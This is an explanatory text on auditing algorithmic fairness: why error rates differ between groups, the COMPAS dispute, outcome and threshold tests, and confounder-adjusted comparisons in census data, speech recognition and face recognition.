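A better use of the errors is to decide whose group membership to find out. In the example of 10,000 people, the model gets 775 predictions wrong and 9,225 right. Suppose the auditor randomly samples 200 people with wrong predictions and 2,000 with right ones, learns their groups, and finds 77 minority members in the first sample and 43 in the second. Scaled up, that is about 298 minority members with wrong predictions and 198 with right ones, so the minority's error rate is about 60 percent. The auditor can't calculate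 this rate without sampling correctly classified people, and needs a larger sample of them because few belong to the minority. A sample of 200 would probably include only four or five.

Hard cases also cause problems for retraining. Suppose the minority's error rate is still 60 percent, but the majority has many ambiguous cases and an error rate of 15 percent. The minority's share of the errors then falls from 39 to 17 percent, even with perfect labels, and most of the extra weight goes to cases that no model could reliably get right. In the earlier example, 100 patients had the same ambiguous test result and 30 of them were ill. Tripling the weight of those 30 makes them count as 90 against the 70 healthy patients, so the retrained model calls all 100 ill and is wrong about 70 instead of 30. That may be worthwhile if a missed illness is much worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't correct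 any unequal treatment. The number of such cases in each group depends on how risk is distributed within it.

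## When groups differ in risk

An error gap can appear even when the labels are correct, the sample is large and the auditor knows everyone's group. If one group is generally at higher risk of the predicted outcome, even the best possible predictor will usually have different error rates for the two groups. Counting false positives and misses separately doesn't remove this effect. An auditor who interprets a gap in either as unequal treatment is assuming that risk has the same distribution in both groups.

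Suppose a court decides which thieves to detain before trial. If released, 90 percent of frequent thieves and 10 percent of occasional thieves would reoffend. Nothing in the records shows which members of each group would reoffend, so the best any model can do is give every frequent thief a 90 percent risk and every occasional thief a 10 percent risk. The court detains everyone whose risk is above 50 percent.

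| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent thieves, all detained | 100 | 10 |
| of whom would reoffend | 90 | 9 |
| Occasional thieves, all released | 10 | 100 |
| of whom would reoffend | 1 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10/19 = 53% | 1/91 = 1% |
| Miss rate | 1/91 = 1% | 10/19 = 53% |

The court applies the same rule to both groups, with a precision of 90 percent and an overall error of 10 percent in each. Yet people who would not reoffend have a 53 percent chance of detention in J and a 1 percent chance in K. In J, 10 of the 19 people who would not reoffend are frequent thieves, and the court can't tell them apart from the 90 frequent thieves who would. In K, only 1 of the 91 people who would not reoffend is a frequent thief.

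### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A threshold sets a standard for the people at the margin, whose risk is just high enough for a positive prediction. If two groups face the same standard, the people at the margin have the same risk in both. But error rates are averages that include people far from the margin, whose risk can differ between groups, so error rates can differ even when the standard is the same. Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

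It also happens when risk varies more gradually. Suppose groups J and K have 1,000 members each, a model estimates everyone's risk correctly, and the threshold is 40 percent.

| Risk | People in J | People in K |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 400 |
| 30% | 200 | 300 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 |
| 70% | 400 | 100 |

The two distributions overlap, but more of J lies above the threshold, and more of it lies far above.

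| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 270/500 = 54% | 130/700 = 19% |
| Miss rate | 70/500 = 14% | 130/300 = 43% |
| Precision | 430/700 = 61% | 170/300 = 57% |

Equal base rates would not be enough to close the gap in false positive rates. Suppose everyone in group J has a risk of 30 percent, while half of group K has a risk of 10 percent and the other half 50 percent. Both base rates are 30 percent, but if both groups have the same threshold, set between 30 and 50 percent, the false positive rate is zero in J and 36 percent in K.

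Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that the spread of a group's estimates depends on how well the recorded features predict the outcome. When the features predict it poorly, the estimates cluster around the group's average. A difference in spread between groups may therefore mean that the developer has worse data on one group, and better data could correct the difference.

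The case for a single threshold rests on costs and benefits. If preventing a crime is worth b and detaining someone costs c, detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × b is greater than c, which means r must be greater than c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50 percent. The threshold is the same for every group if the costs and benefits are the same.

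An auditor with trustworthy risk estimates can calculate the false positive rate that a threshold t should produce in each group:

expected false positive rate = Σ (1 − rᵢ) over people with rᵢ above t / Σ (1 − rᵢ) over everyone

If the measured rates match the expected ones, differences in risk and a single threshold are enough to explain the gap. If one group's measured rate is well above its expected rate, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a lower threshold for that group or scores that overstate its risk.

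### What the arithmetic rules out

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links the false positive rate to three other quantities. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and a model with precision v and miss rate m. The model correctly flags pN(1 − m) people. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v false ones, so the number of false positives is pN(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

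false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a model has a precision of 60 percent and a miss rate of 40 percent in each of two groups, its false positive rate will be 40 percent in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and 17 percent in a group with a base rate of 30 percent. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can therefore equalise at most two of precision, miss rate and false positive rate, unless it makes no false positives.

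Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Let a be the average score of people who have the outcome, and b the average score of people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

If a and b are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0.

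These results don't show which measure to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that are all flawed. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its useful properties. A model can satisfy both spanning and equalized odds even when base rates differ.

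### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of its scores in Broward County, Florida. The reporters counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk, a division COMPAS does not use. They then checked whether police arrested each person again. Long (2020) gives their figures and the rearrest rates in *Fairness in machine learning*. The last two rows below are approximate values derived from those numbers.

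| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.9% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | about 63% | about 59% |
| Overall error | about 36% | about 33% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, even though race was not one of its inputs. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have a low score.

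The developer, then called Northpointe, replied in July that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. According to Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Northpointe stressed that COMPAS made mistakes at roughly equal rates for Black and white defendants, which ProPublica had conceded, and that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belonged to. Anthony Flores and colleagues reanalysed the data and also found that a score meant much the same for both groups.

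ProPublica's figures show that error rates differed between Black and white defendants, but they can't show that COMPAS applied a harsher standard to Black defendants. By Chouldechova's identity, if precision and miss rates had been equal, rearrest rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The rest of the pattern also fits a single threshold, because the higher-risk group has more false positives, fewer misses and slightly higher precision, as J does in the example with four levels of risk.

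Northpointe's measure shows that a court could read a score the same way for Black and white defendants, but not that the score makes good use of the available information or that the court should detain people because of it. Both sides used rearrest as the label, so neither analysis could detect bias in whom police arrest.

Corbett-Davies and Goel examined whether the false positives came from worse information about Black defendants. They fitted their own model of rearrest for violent crime. In their data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for such a crime. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.76 at ranking Black defendants by risk and 0.75 at ranking white defendants. Its false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants, so worse information about them did not explain the difference.

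They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average risk. At a 25 percent threshold, the false positive rates became equal when the ranking score for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would have recorded this as an improvement.

Another way to equalise the rates is to use separate thresholds, about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white ones. (The paper gives these figures the other way round, but that would widen the gap and contradict its argument.) Some white defendants would then go to jail at a risk level at which Black defendants go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that Black communities could lose too, because a released defendant's victims often live in the same community.

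A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose 400 defendants in a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 100 of them, a false positive rate of 25 percent. Police then arrest 600 more members of the group for minor drug offences. The court releases them all, and none reoffends. The false positive rate drops to 10 percent, although the same 100 people are in jail and 600 more have been arrested.

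By Northpointe's own measure, COMPAS failed most clearly in how it scored women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50 percent of the time and men with the same score more than 60 percent. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes ProPublica's finding that 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended. Downey finds that COMPAS overstated women's risk at every level. A court that relied on the scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

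### Calibration can hide discrimination

A lender can satisfy calibration within groups while using features that put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose 800 Black and 200 white people from the same district apply for loans. In each group, half have a 10 percent risk of default and half have a 50 percent risk, and the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 20 percent. If it used incomes and credit histories, it would lend to 400 Black and 100 white applicants. Instead, it uses only the postcode and estimates everyone's risk at the district average of 30 percent.

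That score is calibrated for both groups, since 30 percent of each would default. But the bank refuses everybody, including 500 creditworthy people, 400 of whom are Black. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. An auditor who calculated expected false positive rates from the bank's own scores would not detect it either. The auditor has to fit a new model with the features the bank ignored and check whether it gives different scores to people the bank scored the same.

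Calibration is also a weak check when a tool reports only broad categories such as "low" and "high". A developer can set a different cut-off for each group so that people rated "high" reoffend at the same rate in both. The categories then look calibrated, although people with the same risk can be rated differently depending on their group.

### Testing decisions at the margin

Outcome tests, an older method from studies of lending and policing, compare how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally safe minority applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that differences in risk can mislead this test too.

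The table with four levels of risk also applies to police searches if risk is the chance that a driver is carrying something illegal. Officers who search every driver above 40 percent find something in 61 percent of their searches of J and 57 percent of their searches of K. They apply the same standard to both groups, even though the lower success rate for K suggests that they search its members on weaker evidence.

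The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the officers lower the threshold to 20 percent for J only. They then search another 200 members of J, whose risk is 30 percent, but not the 300 members of K with the same risk. J's success rate falls to 54 percent, close to K's 57 percent, and an auditor with a moderate-sized sample would probably see no difference.

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which estimates each group's threshold and its distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. But search and success rates alone can't determine a whole distribution, so the estimated thresholds depend partly on the shape the researchers assume.

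A more robust approach compares both search rates and success rates, without estimating the distributions. In the example, officers with a single threshold search J more often than K (70 percent against 30) and succeed more often with J. After they lower J's threshold, they search 90 percent of J but succeed less often than with K. Searching a group more often but with less success is evidence of a lower standard for that group, provided that the ratio of J's numbers to K's rises steadily with risk, as it does in the table.

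That condition can fail. In the example where both base rates are 30 percent, officers using a single threshold of 20 percent would search everyone in J and succeed 30 percent of the time, but search half of K and succeed 50 percent of the time. The combined test would wrongly suggest discrimination against J. The test is also inconclusive when one group is searched more often and those searches succeed more often.

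### How much of a gap a difference in risk can excuse

Auditors can also compare decisions about people in different groups who have the same estimated risk. In the court example, this risk-adjusted comparison shows no gap, because the court treats all frequent thieves alike and all occasional thieves alike. The comparison depends on good estimates of risk. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* that these are often unavailable when outcomes are known only for some people, such as defendants whom a court released.

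Risk adjustment can also hide disparities that a small difference in risk doesn't justify. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an example in which everyone in one group has a 51 percent chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49 percent chance. With a threshold of 50 percent, the false positive rate is 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second. No two people with the same risk are treated differently, so a risk-adjusted comparison shows no disparity, even though the groups' risks are almost identical.

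Menghani and colleagues propose excusing a gap only in proportion to the difference in risk. A group S passes if

false positive rate in S − false positive rate elsewhere ≤ λ × (risk in S − risk elsewhere)

where risk means the average true risk among people without the outcome, since only they can be false positives. If S has no higher risk than everyone else, it must have no higher false positive rate. The user chooses λ. Setting it to zero requires equal rates, while a very large λ lets almost any difference in risk excuse any gap.

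In the example with 51 and 49 percent, λ would have to be at least 50 for the gap to meet the criterion. In the court example, where the average risk of people who would not reoffend is 52 percent in J and 11 percent in K, a λ of 1.25 is enough. Menghani and colleagues found that COMPAS, with one threshold for everyone, had a false positive rate of 44.8 percent for Black defendants and 22.0 percent for everyone else. They also found that this gap violated the criterion for any λ below 3.

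They calculate λ by adding the cost of a false positive to the cost of a miss and dividing the sum by the cost of an imbalance between groups. If all three costs are equal, λ is 2, and COMPAS fails the criterion. Someone who thinks the imbalance matters only half as much as either error would choose 4, and COMPAS would pass. Anyone applying the criterion has to state how they weigh these costs, but the criterion can't show which weighting is right.

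The criterion is useful for finding faults in a model. When the researchers introduced a subtle bias by raising the predictions for a randomly chosen group, an intermediate λ was best at detecting it. With λ at zero, ordinary gaps between groups with different base rates hid the bias, and with a very large λ the criterion allowed it. But the true risks usually have to be estimated by a model fitted to the same records. If police arrest members of one group more readily, the group's estimated risk will be too high and the criterion will allow too large a gap.

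### Whether error rates should be equal

Long argues that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness and are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Any procedure that relies on predictions can make wrong decisions about people. On this view, the procedure is fair if it gives proper weight to each person's interests when setting the threshold. Once the threshold is right, the scores must be calibrated so that the threshold means the same thing for everyone.

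In one of Long's examples, a caving trip is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers estimate height from stride length and exclude anyone with a long stride. They might wrongly exclude 40 of 80 shorter men but only 20 of 100 shorter women, because more men have long strides. A given stride predicts height equally well for both sexes, and the organisers treat everyone with the same stride alike.

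Long also imagines a program that uses COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money. This is a strong objection to treating equal rates as a goal in every setting, but Long does not conclude that courts' use of COMPAS is fair.

Hellman disagrees about what the measures are for. Calibration helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what to do, which also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies if there was a bat in the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction.

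The ratio of false positives to misses can indicate how a decision maker weighs the two errors. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every miss among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. If the difference came from a deliberate choice to worry less about jailing innocent Black people, it would be discrimination.

But Hellman accepts that the ratio alone can't establish this, because it also depends on how much evidence there is against the people in each group. She treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion, and thinks the people who use an algorithm must then check the data more carefully and ask where the difference in base rates came from. This is a weaker demand than equal error rates, and most of Long's argument doesn't count against it.

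Another defence of equal error rates redefines an error as misjudging someone's actual risk. In the usual audit, a frequent thief with a 90 percent chance of reoffending who doesn't reoffend counts as a false positive, even though the court was right about that person's risk. Under the new definition, the court in the example makes no errors in either group. But nobody can observe a person's true chance of reoffending, so an auditor can't count such errors directly.

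Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects. This principle can lead to either measure. If only a person's actual future conduct can justify detention, those who would not reoffend should all have the same chance of release, which requires equal false positive rates. If estimated risk can justify detention, the false positive rates can differ. Much of the dispute is therefore about what can justify detaining someone, and comparing error rates can't settle that.

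Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

Others object to comparing only the people the algorithm scores. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, would ask whether the algorithm does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including the victims of crimes that detention could prevent. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people the algorithm scores. A benefit to other members of a defendant's group does not show that the court treated that defendant fairly.

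### When base rates record past injustice

A group's higher base rate can explain an error gap, but the higher rate may itself result from unfair treatment. The records may overstate the group's risk, since rearrest depends on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. Even if the records are accurate, the higher risk may result from earlier mistreatment.

Hellman calls this second problem compounding injustice. Suppose poor education predicts reoffending, and Black defendants more often left school early because their schools were worse. An algorithm that uses education then treats them worse because others treated them unfairly before. The same concern arises if a parole board keeps people in prison longer because they suffered abuse as children, even if abuse predicts reoffending.

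*Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (Russell, 2020) attributes much of the racial difference in US base rates to structural causes such as housing policy and policing. In one study it cites of young people already in the justice system, 33.0 percent of Black youths and 19.9 percent of white youths in Virginia reoffended by the study's measure. In Florida the figures were 40.4 and 33.8 percent. Many official evaluations of risk tools don't report base rates by race, so readers can't tell how large an error gap to expect from a single threshold.

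Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to these differences but argue that it doesn't make today's risk estimates inaccurate. Changing the scores would not undo the discrimination, and could lead a court to detain people who pose little risk. They allow for different thresholds where the consequences differ, for example if detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one.

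Their reply answers the charge that the model is inaccurate, but it doesn't show that a court may detain someone based on an accurate estimate. The philosopher Lee-Stronach argues that relying on algorithms is procedurally unjust where society is structurally unjust, because algorithms are too coarse to determine which cases are alike. Two defendants with the same number of arrests may not be alike if police patrol one of their neighbourhoods far more heavily.

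Mayson, a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such risks can't justify state coercion. Where courts can measure risk reliably, she wants them to respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. If a high COMPAS score led to an offer of housing or job training, a false positive would give help to someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, and a false negative would leave someone who needed help without it.

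## Comparing like with like

Groups can differ in more than risk. One group's photographs may be darker or its recordings noisier, and a model may do badly on dark photographs and noisy recordings whoever is in them. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It differs between groups and also affects error, so an auditor can mistake its effect for an effect of group membership. The auditor separates the two effects by comparing members of different groups who are alike in the suspected factor.

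Suppose a model is wrong on 5 percent of easy cases and 25 percent of hard ones, whichever group they come from. Groups A and B each have 1,000 cases, and 80 percent of A's cases are easy, compared with 40 percent of B's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 800 | 400 |
| of which the model gets wrong | 40 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Hard cases | 200 | 600 |
| of which the model gets wrong | 50 (25%) | 150 (25%) |
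| All errors | 90 (9%) | 170 (17%) |

The error gap is eight points. To remove the effect of the mix, the auditor recalculates both error rates with the same shares of easy and hard cases:

adjusted error = share of easy cases × error on easy cases + share of hard cases × error on hard cases

Weighting both groups to 60 percent easy cases gives each an adjusted error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25, or 13 percent. The original gap therefore came entirely from B's larger share of hard cases.

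Adjustment often removes only part of a gap. Suppose the model's error rate on hard cases is 35 percent in B and still 25 percent in A. B's overall error is then 23 percent, and the gap is 14 points. If the auditor gives A the same mix of cases as B, A's error rises to 17 percent and a gap of 6 points remains. If the auditor instead gives B A's mix, B's error falls to 11 percent and only 2 points remain. Both results are correct. They differ because the groups' error rates differ only on hard cases, and B has more of those. An auditor should say which mix the adjustment uses and also report the ten-point gap on hard cases.

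### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with one other group. They reweight the population until it has the group's mix of cases, then calculate

difference = the group's own error − the reweighted population's error

In the original example, the population has 1,200 easy cases and 800 hard ones. To match B, the auditor gives each case a weight equal to the chance that a case of its kind belongs to B, which is 400/1,200 for an easy case and 600/800 for a hard one. The weighted population has 400 easy cases and 600 hard ones, so its error rate is 17 percent, the same as B's.

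This is simple arithmetic when there are only two kinds of case. With dozens of features, hardly any two people are exactly alike, so the auditor trains a second model to estimate the probability that someone with given features belongs to the group, and uses that probability as the weight. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so no single person can dominate the result. If the auditor instead reweights one group to resemble another, one person can receive a very large weight, because the calculation divides by probabilities that may be close to zero.

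The disadvantage is that the population includes the group itself. When B's error on hard cases is 35 percent, the population's is 32.5 percent, because three quarters of those cases are B's own. The reweighted population's overall error is 21.5 percent, and B's is 23 percent. The measured difference is only 1.5 points, although the model's error on hard cases is ten points higher for B than for everyone else. For each kind of case, the measured difference equals the true difference between the group and everyone else, multiplied by the share of those cases that belong to everyone else. A small difference can therefore mean either that the model treats similar people alike or that there are few similar people outside the group to compare it with.

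### Four ways in which groups can differ

The auditor still has to decide what to hold constant. Pfohl and colleagues approach this with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some of their graphs the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, while in others the outcome causes the features, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. Some unrecorded factor that is more common in one group, such as poverty, also affects the features or the outcome. They do not treat group membership itself as a cause of either.

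They describe four simple patterns:

- **Covariate shift.** The groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same risk. For example, one group smokes more, and smoking is equally dangerous in both.
- **Outcome shift.** The groups have the same features, but the same features carry a different risk. For example, both groups smoke equally, but one works with asbestos and nobody recorded that.
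- **Label shift.** The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both. For example, one group has more pneumonia, and pneumonia produces the same shadows in everyone.
- **Presentation shift.** The outcome is equally common but looks different. For example, a rash that is red on light skin may be purple or brown on dark skin.

Two more graphs combine these patterns, one with covariate and outcome shift together and the other with label and presentation shift.

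The best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six graphs, whether or not group membership is one of its inputs. Performance depends on the joint distribution of scores and outcomes, which generally differs between groups in every graph. The previous section's example with four risk levels, where correct risk estimates still led to unequal error rates, was a case of covariate shift.

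### Which variable explains the gap

Pfohl and colleagues say a variable explains a gap between groups if the gap disappears once the groups have the same distribution of that variable. They consider three candidates: the features, the true outcome and the model's score.

| Pattern | Any model that ignores group | Best possible model that uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | features | features or score |
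| Label shift | outcome | score |
| Outcome shift | none of the three | score |
| Presentation shift | none of the three | score |

Under covariate shift, the score also explains the gap for the best possible model that ignores group. If a model uses group but fits the data poorly, a gap may remain no matter which of the three variables the auditor holds constant.

Under label shift, for example, whether the model uses group membership matters a great deal. Suppose half of group J and a tenth of group K have an illness, and the groups are the same size. A test is positive for 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people in both groups. A positive result then means an 80 percent risk in J but only a 31 percent risk in K.

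A model that ignores group membership gives everyone with a positive result a risk of 63 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, it flags them all and misses 20 percent of the ill people in each group, so an auditor who compares ill people across the groups finds no gap. The best model that uses group membership flags positive results in J but not in K, so it misses 20 percent of the ill people in J and every ill person in K. Yet it makes fewer errors overall than the first model, because it doesn't flag the many healthy people in K who test positive.

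In the table, the score explains the second model's gap, since each score is accurate. But the only scores are 80 and 20 percent in J, and 31 and 3 percent in K. Nobody in K has the same score as anybody in J, so the explanation isn't based on comparing people with the same score.

The variable held constant also determines what the adjustment tests. Holding the score constant tests sufficiency, the condition that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. If the model ignores group, holding the features constant tests whether people with the same features have the same risk in both groups. That is a fact about the data, and it is little evidence of whether the developer did a good job.

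### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked the table on artificial data from the six graphs and from a seventh setting, in which the features almost reveal a person's group. In each setting they trained models on 50,000 records and tested them on 20,000. Some models ignored group, some used it as a feature, and others were trained separately for each group.

The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored group, holding the features constant removed the differences in performance only under covariate shift and in the seventh setting. Holding the outcome constant removed them only under label shift, and only if the model ignored group. Using group improved the predictions in every setting except covariate shift and the seventh, though often sensitivity rose while specificity fell, or the reverse.

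They then used US census survey data from California for 2013 to 2018 in two prediction tasks. The first was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using features such as education, occupation and hours worked. It covered about 950,000 people, and the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20 percent among Hispanic people to 50 percent among white people. The second was to predict whether a low-income person aged 65 or under had public health insurance. It covered about 729,000 people, and enrolment ranged from 29 percent among Asian people to 51 percent among Black people.

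On the income task, the features explained much more of the differences between racial groups, and adding race improved the model only slightly. On the insurance task, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. People of different races with the same recorded age, income, disability and citizenship evidently differ in how often they have public insurance. A model that ignores race will therefore overestimate enrolment for some groups and underestimate it for others.

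Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the adjusted comparison tested which graph was plausible. The income result is close to what covariate shift would produce, but the insurance result is not. The income gaps could still be unfair, because if employers keep Hispanic workers out of well-paid occupations, occupation will explain part of a gap that began with discrimination.

A modelling fault can appear alongside these differences, as it did for a small group called "Other", with 8,910 people in the income data. The same score from the model that ignored race meant something different for this group than for everyone else. Adding race as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group badly because the group had so few members.

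### Matched speakers in speech recognition

An auditor who can't reweight a whole population can match individual cases instead. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) did this in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Those systems are now old, but the design is still a good example. The researchers used interviews with Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, D.C.; and Rochester, New York; and with white speakers in two parts of California.

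Older speakers, men and longer clips might all produce more errors, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated the probability that a clip came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, then paired each clip from one race with a clip from the other that had almost the same probability. Two clips in a pair may differ in these characteristics, but the two sets have similar ages, genders and lengths overall. Matching left 2,141 clips from each race.

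"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" tested five commercial systems on clips of Black and white speakers, matched by age, gender and clip length. It measured word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The rate averaged 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Because the clips were matched, differences in age, gender and clip length do not explain the gap.

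The words themselves might explain the difference in error between the groups. To test this, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
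| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the racial gap on these phrases as equally large. The ratio is still about two to one, but the average gap is about 10 percentage points instead of 16. They also found that publicly available language models could predict Black speakers' word sequences more easily than white speakers', so vocabulary and grammar are unlikely to be the cause. They concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the developers trained them on too little speech from Black people.

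Comparing identical phrases rules out differences in wording, but not in recording or region. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape, while the others were digital. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged both limitations but thought them unlikely to affect the main results.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, found that recording quality may matter a great deal. They ran OpenAI's Whisper on a later release of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Whisper's word error rate was 56 percent on the Princeville tapes, but 29 percent on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville in a professionally recorded documentary. The speakers came from the same town and the interviews were similar,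 so recording quality probably accounts for much of the difference. Some of it may arise because film-makers tend to choose people who speak clearly and cut the parts that are hard to follow.

But tape can't explain the whole racial gap in the original study. The Washington interviews were digital, and the median error there was 31 percent, compared with 18 and 15 percent at the two California sites. The Rochester interviews were also digital, but the median error there was 20 percent, about the same as in California. The Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak to varying degrees, and the Princeville speakers used the most. Princeville therefore had both heavy use of the dialect and poor recordings, and we can't tell from the interviews alone how much each contributed to the error.

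Later studies removed some of these differences. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) used speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest. Across four commercial systems, the average word error rate was 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. The gap was ten points for Google and Apple, two for Amazon and zero for IBM. The average gap was much smaller than the 16 points in the earlier study, but the systems were also newer, so region may not explain all of the change.

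Ezema, Chandler and colleagues also matched speech on background noise in *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria* (2025). They ran Whisper on online mathematics lessons by 18 Black and 16 white tutors, and matched 6,286 utterances from each group on length, noise, and the tutor's pronouns and graduation year (a stand-in for age). The word error rate was 48 percent for Black tutors and 39 percent for white tutors. On 3,042 pairs of identical phrases with similar noise levels, the rates were 58 and 52 percent. These rates are higher partly because the researchers cut each phrase out of its sentence, removing context that helps Whisper recognize the words.

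The gap thus fell from nine points to six. It also affected the results of a program that used the transcripts to detect good teaching techniques, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Human coders found these techniques in 27 percent of Black tutors' utterances and 23 percent of white tutors', but the program found them in 20 percent for both groups when it used Whisper's transcripts.

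Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, including one in which everyone reads the same passage. They compared accents rather than Black and white speakers. For each set, they measured how much worse the systems did on the accent with the highest average error than on a standard American or British accent. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. Picking the worst of up to 22 accents exaggerates the size of the gap, but it is less likely to explain why most of the gaps did not shrink.

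### Lighting and hair in face recognition

Wu, Albiero and Krishnapriya (2022) applied the same approach to photographs in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*. They found that the faces of Black and white people differed greatly in brightness even when the photographer controlled the lighting. Two photographs of different people were more likely to produce a false match if both were underexposed or both overexposed, because such images show less facial detail.

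*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compares police photographs of Black and white women to see how much of a gap between groups is due to lighting. It looks only at pairs of photographs of the same person, where a higher similarity score is better. White women had lower scores, possibly because of overexposure. In about a fifth of the white women's photographs, at least a quarter of the facial skin was almost pure white.

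The researchers measured the gap as the distance between the two groups' score distributions, and tried three ways of balancing the lighting:

1. They matched pairs on how much the brightness changed between the two photographs. The distance fell by 24 percent with the 10,000 best-matched pairs from each group, and by 47 percent with the best 1,000.
2. They kept only pairs in which the pattern of light and dark on the face met certain conditions. The distance fell by up to 58 percent.
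3. They matched the full range of brightness across all four photographs, two of a white woman and two of a Black woman. The distance fell by 27 to 33 percent.

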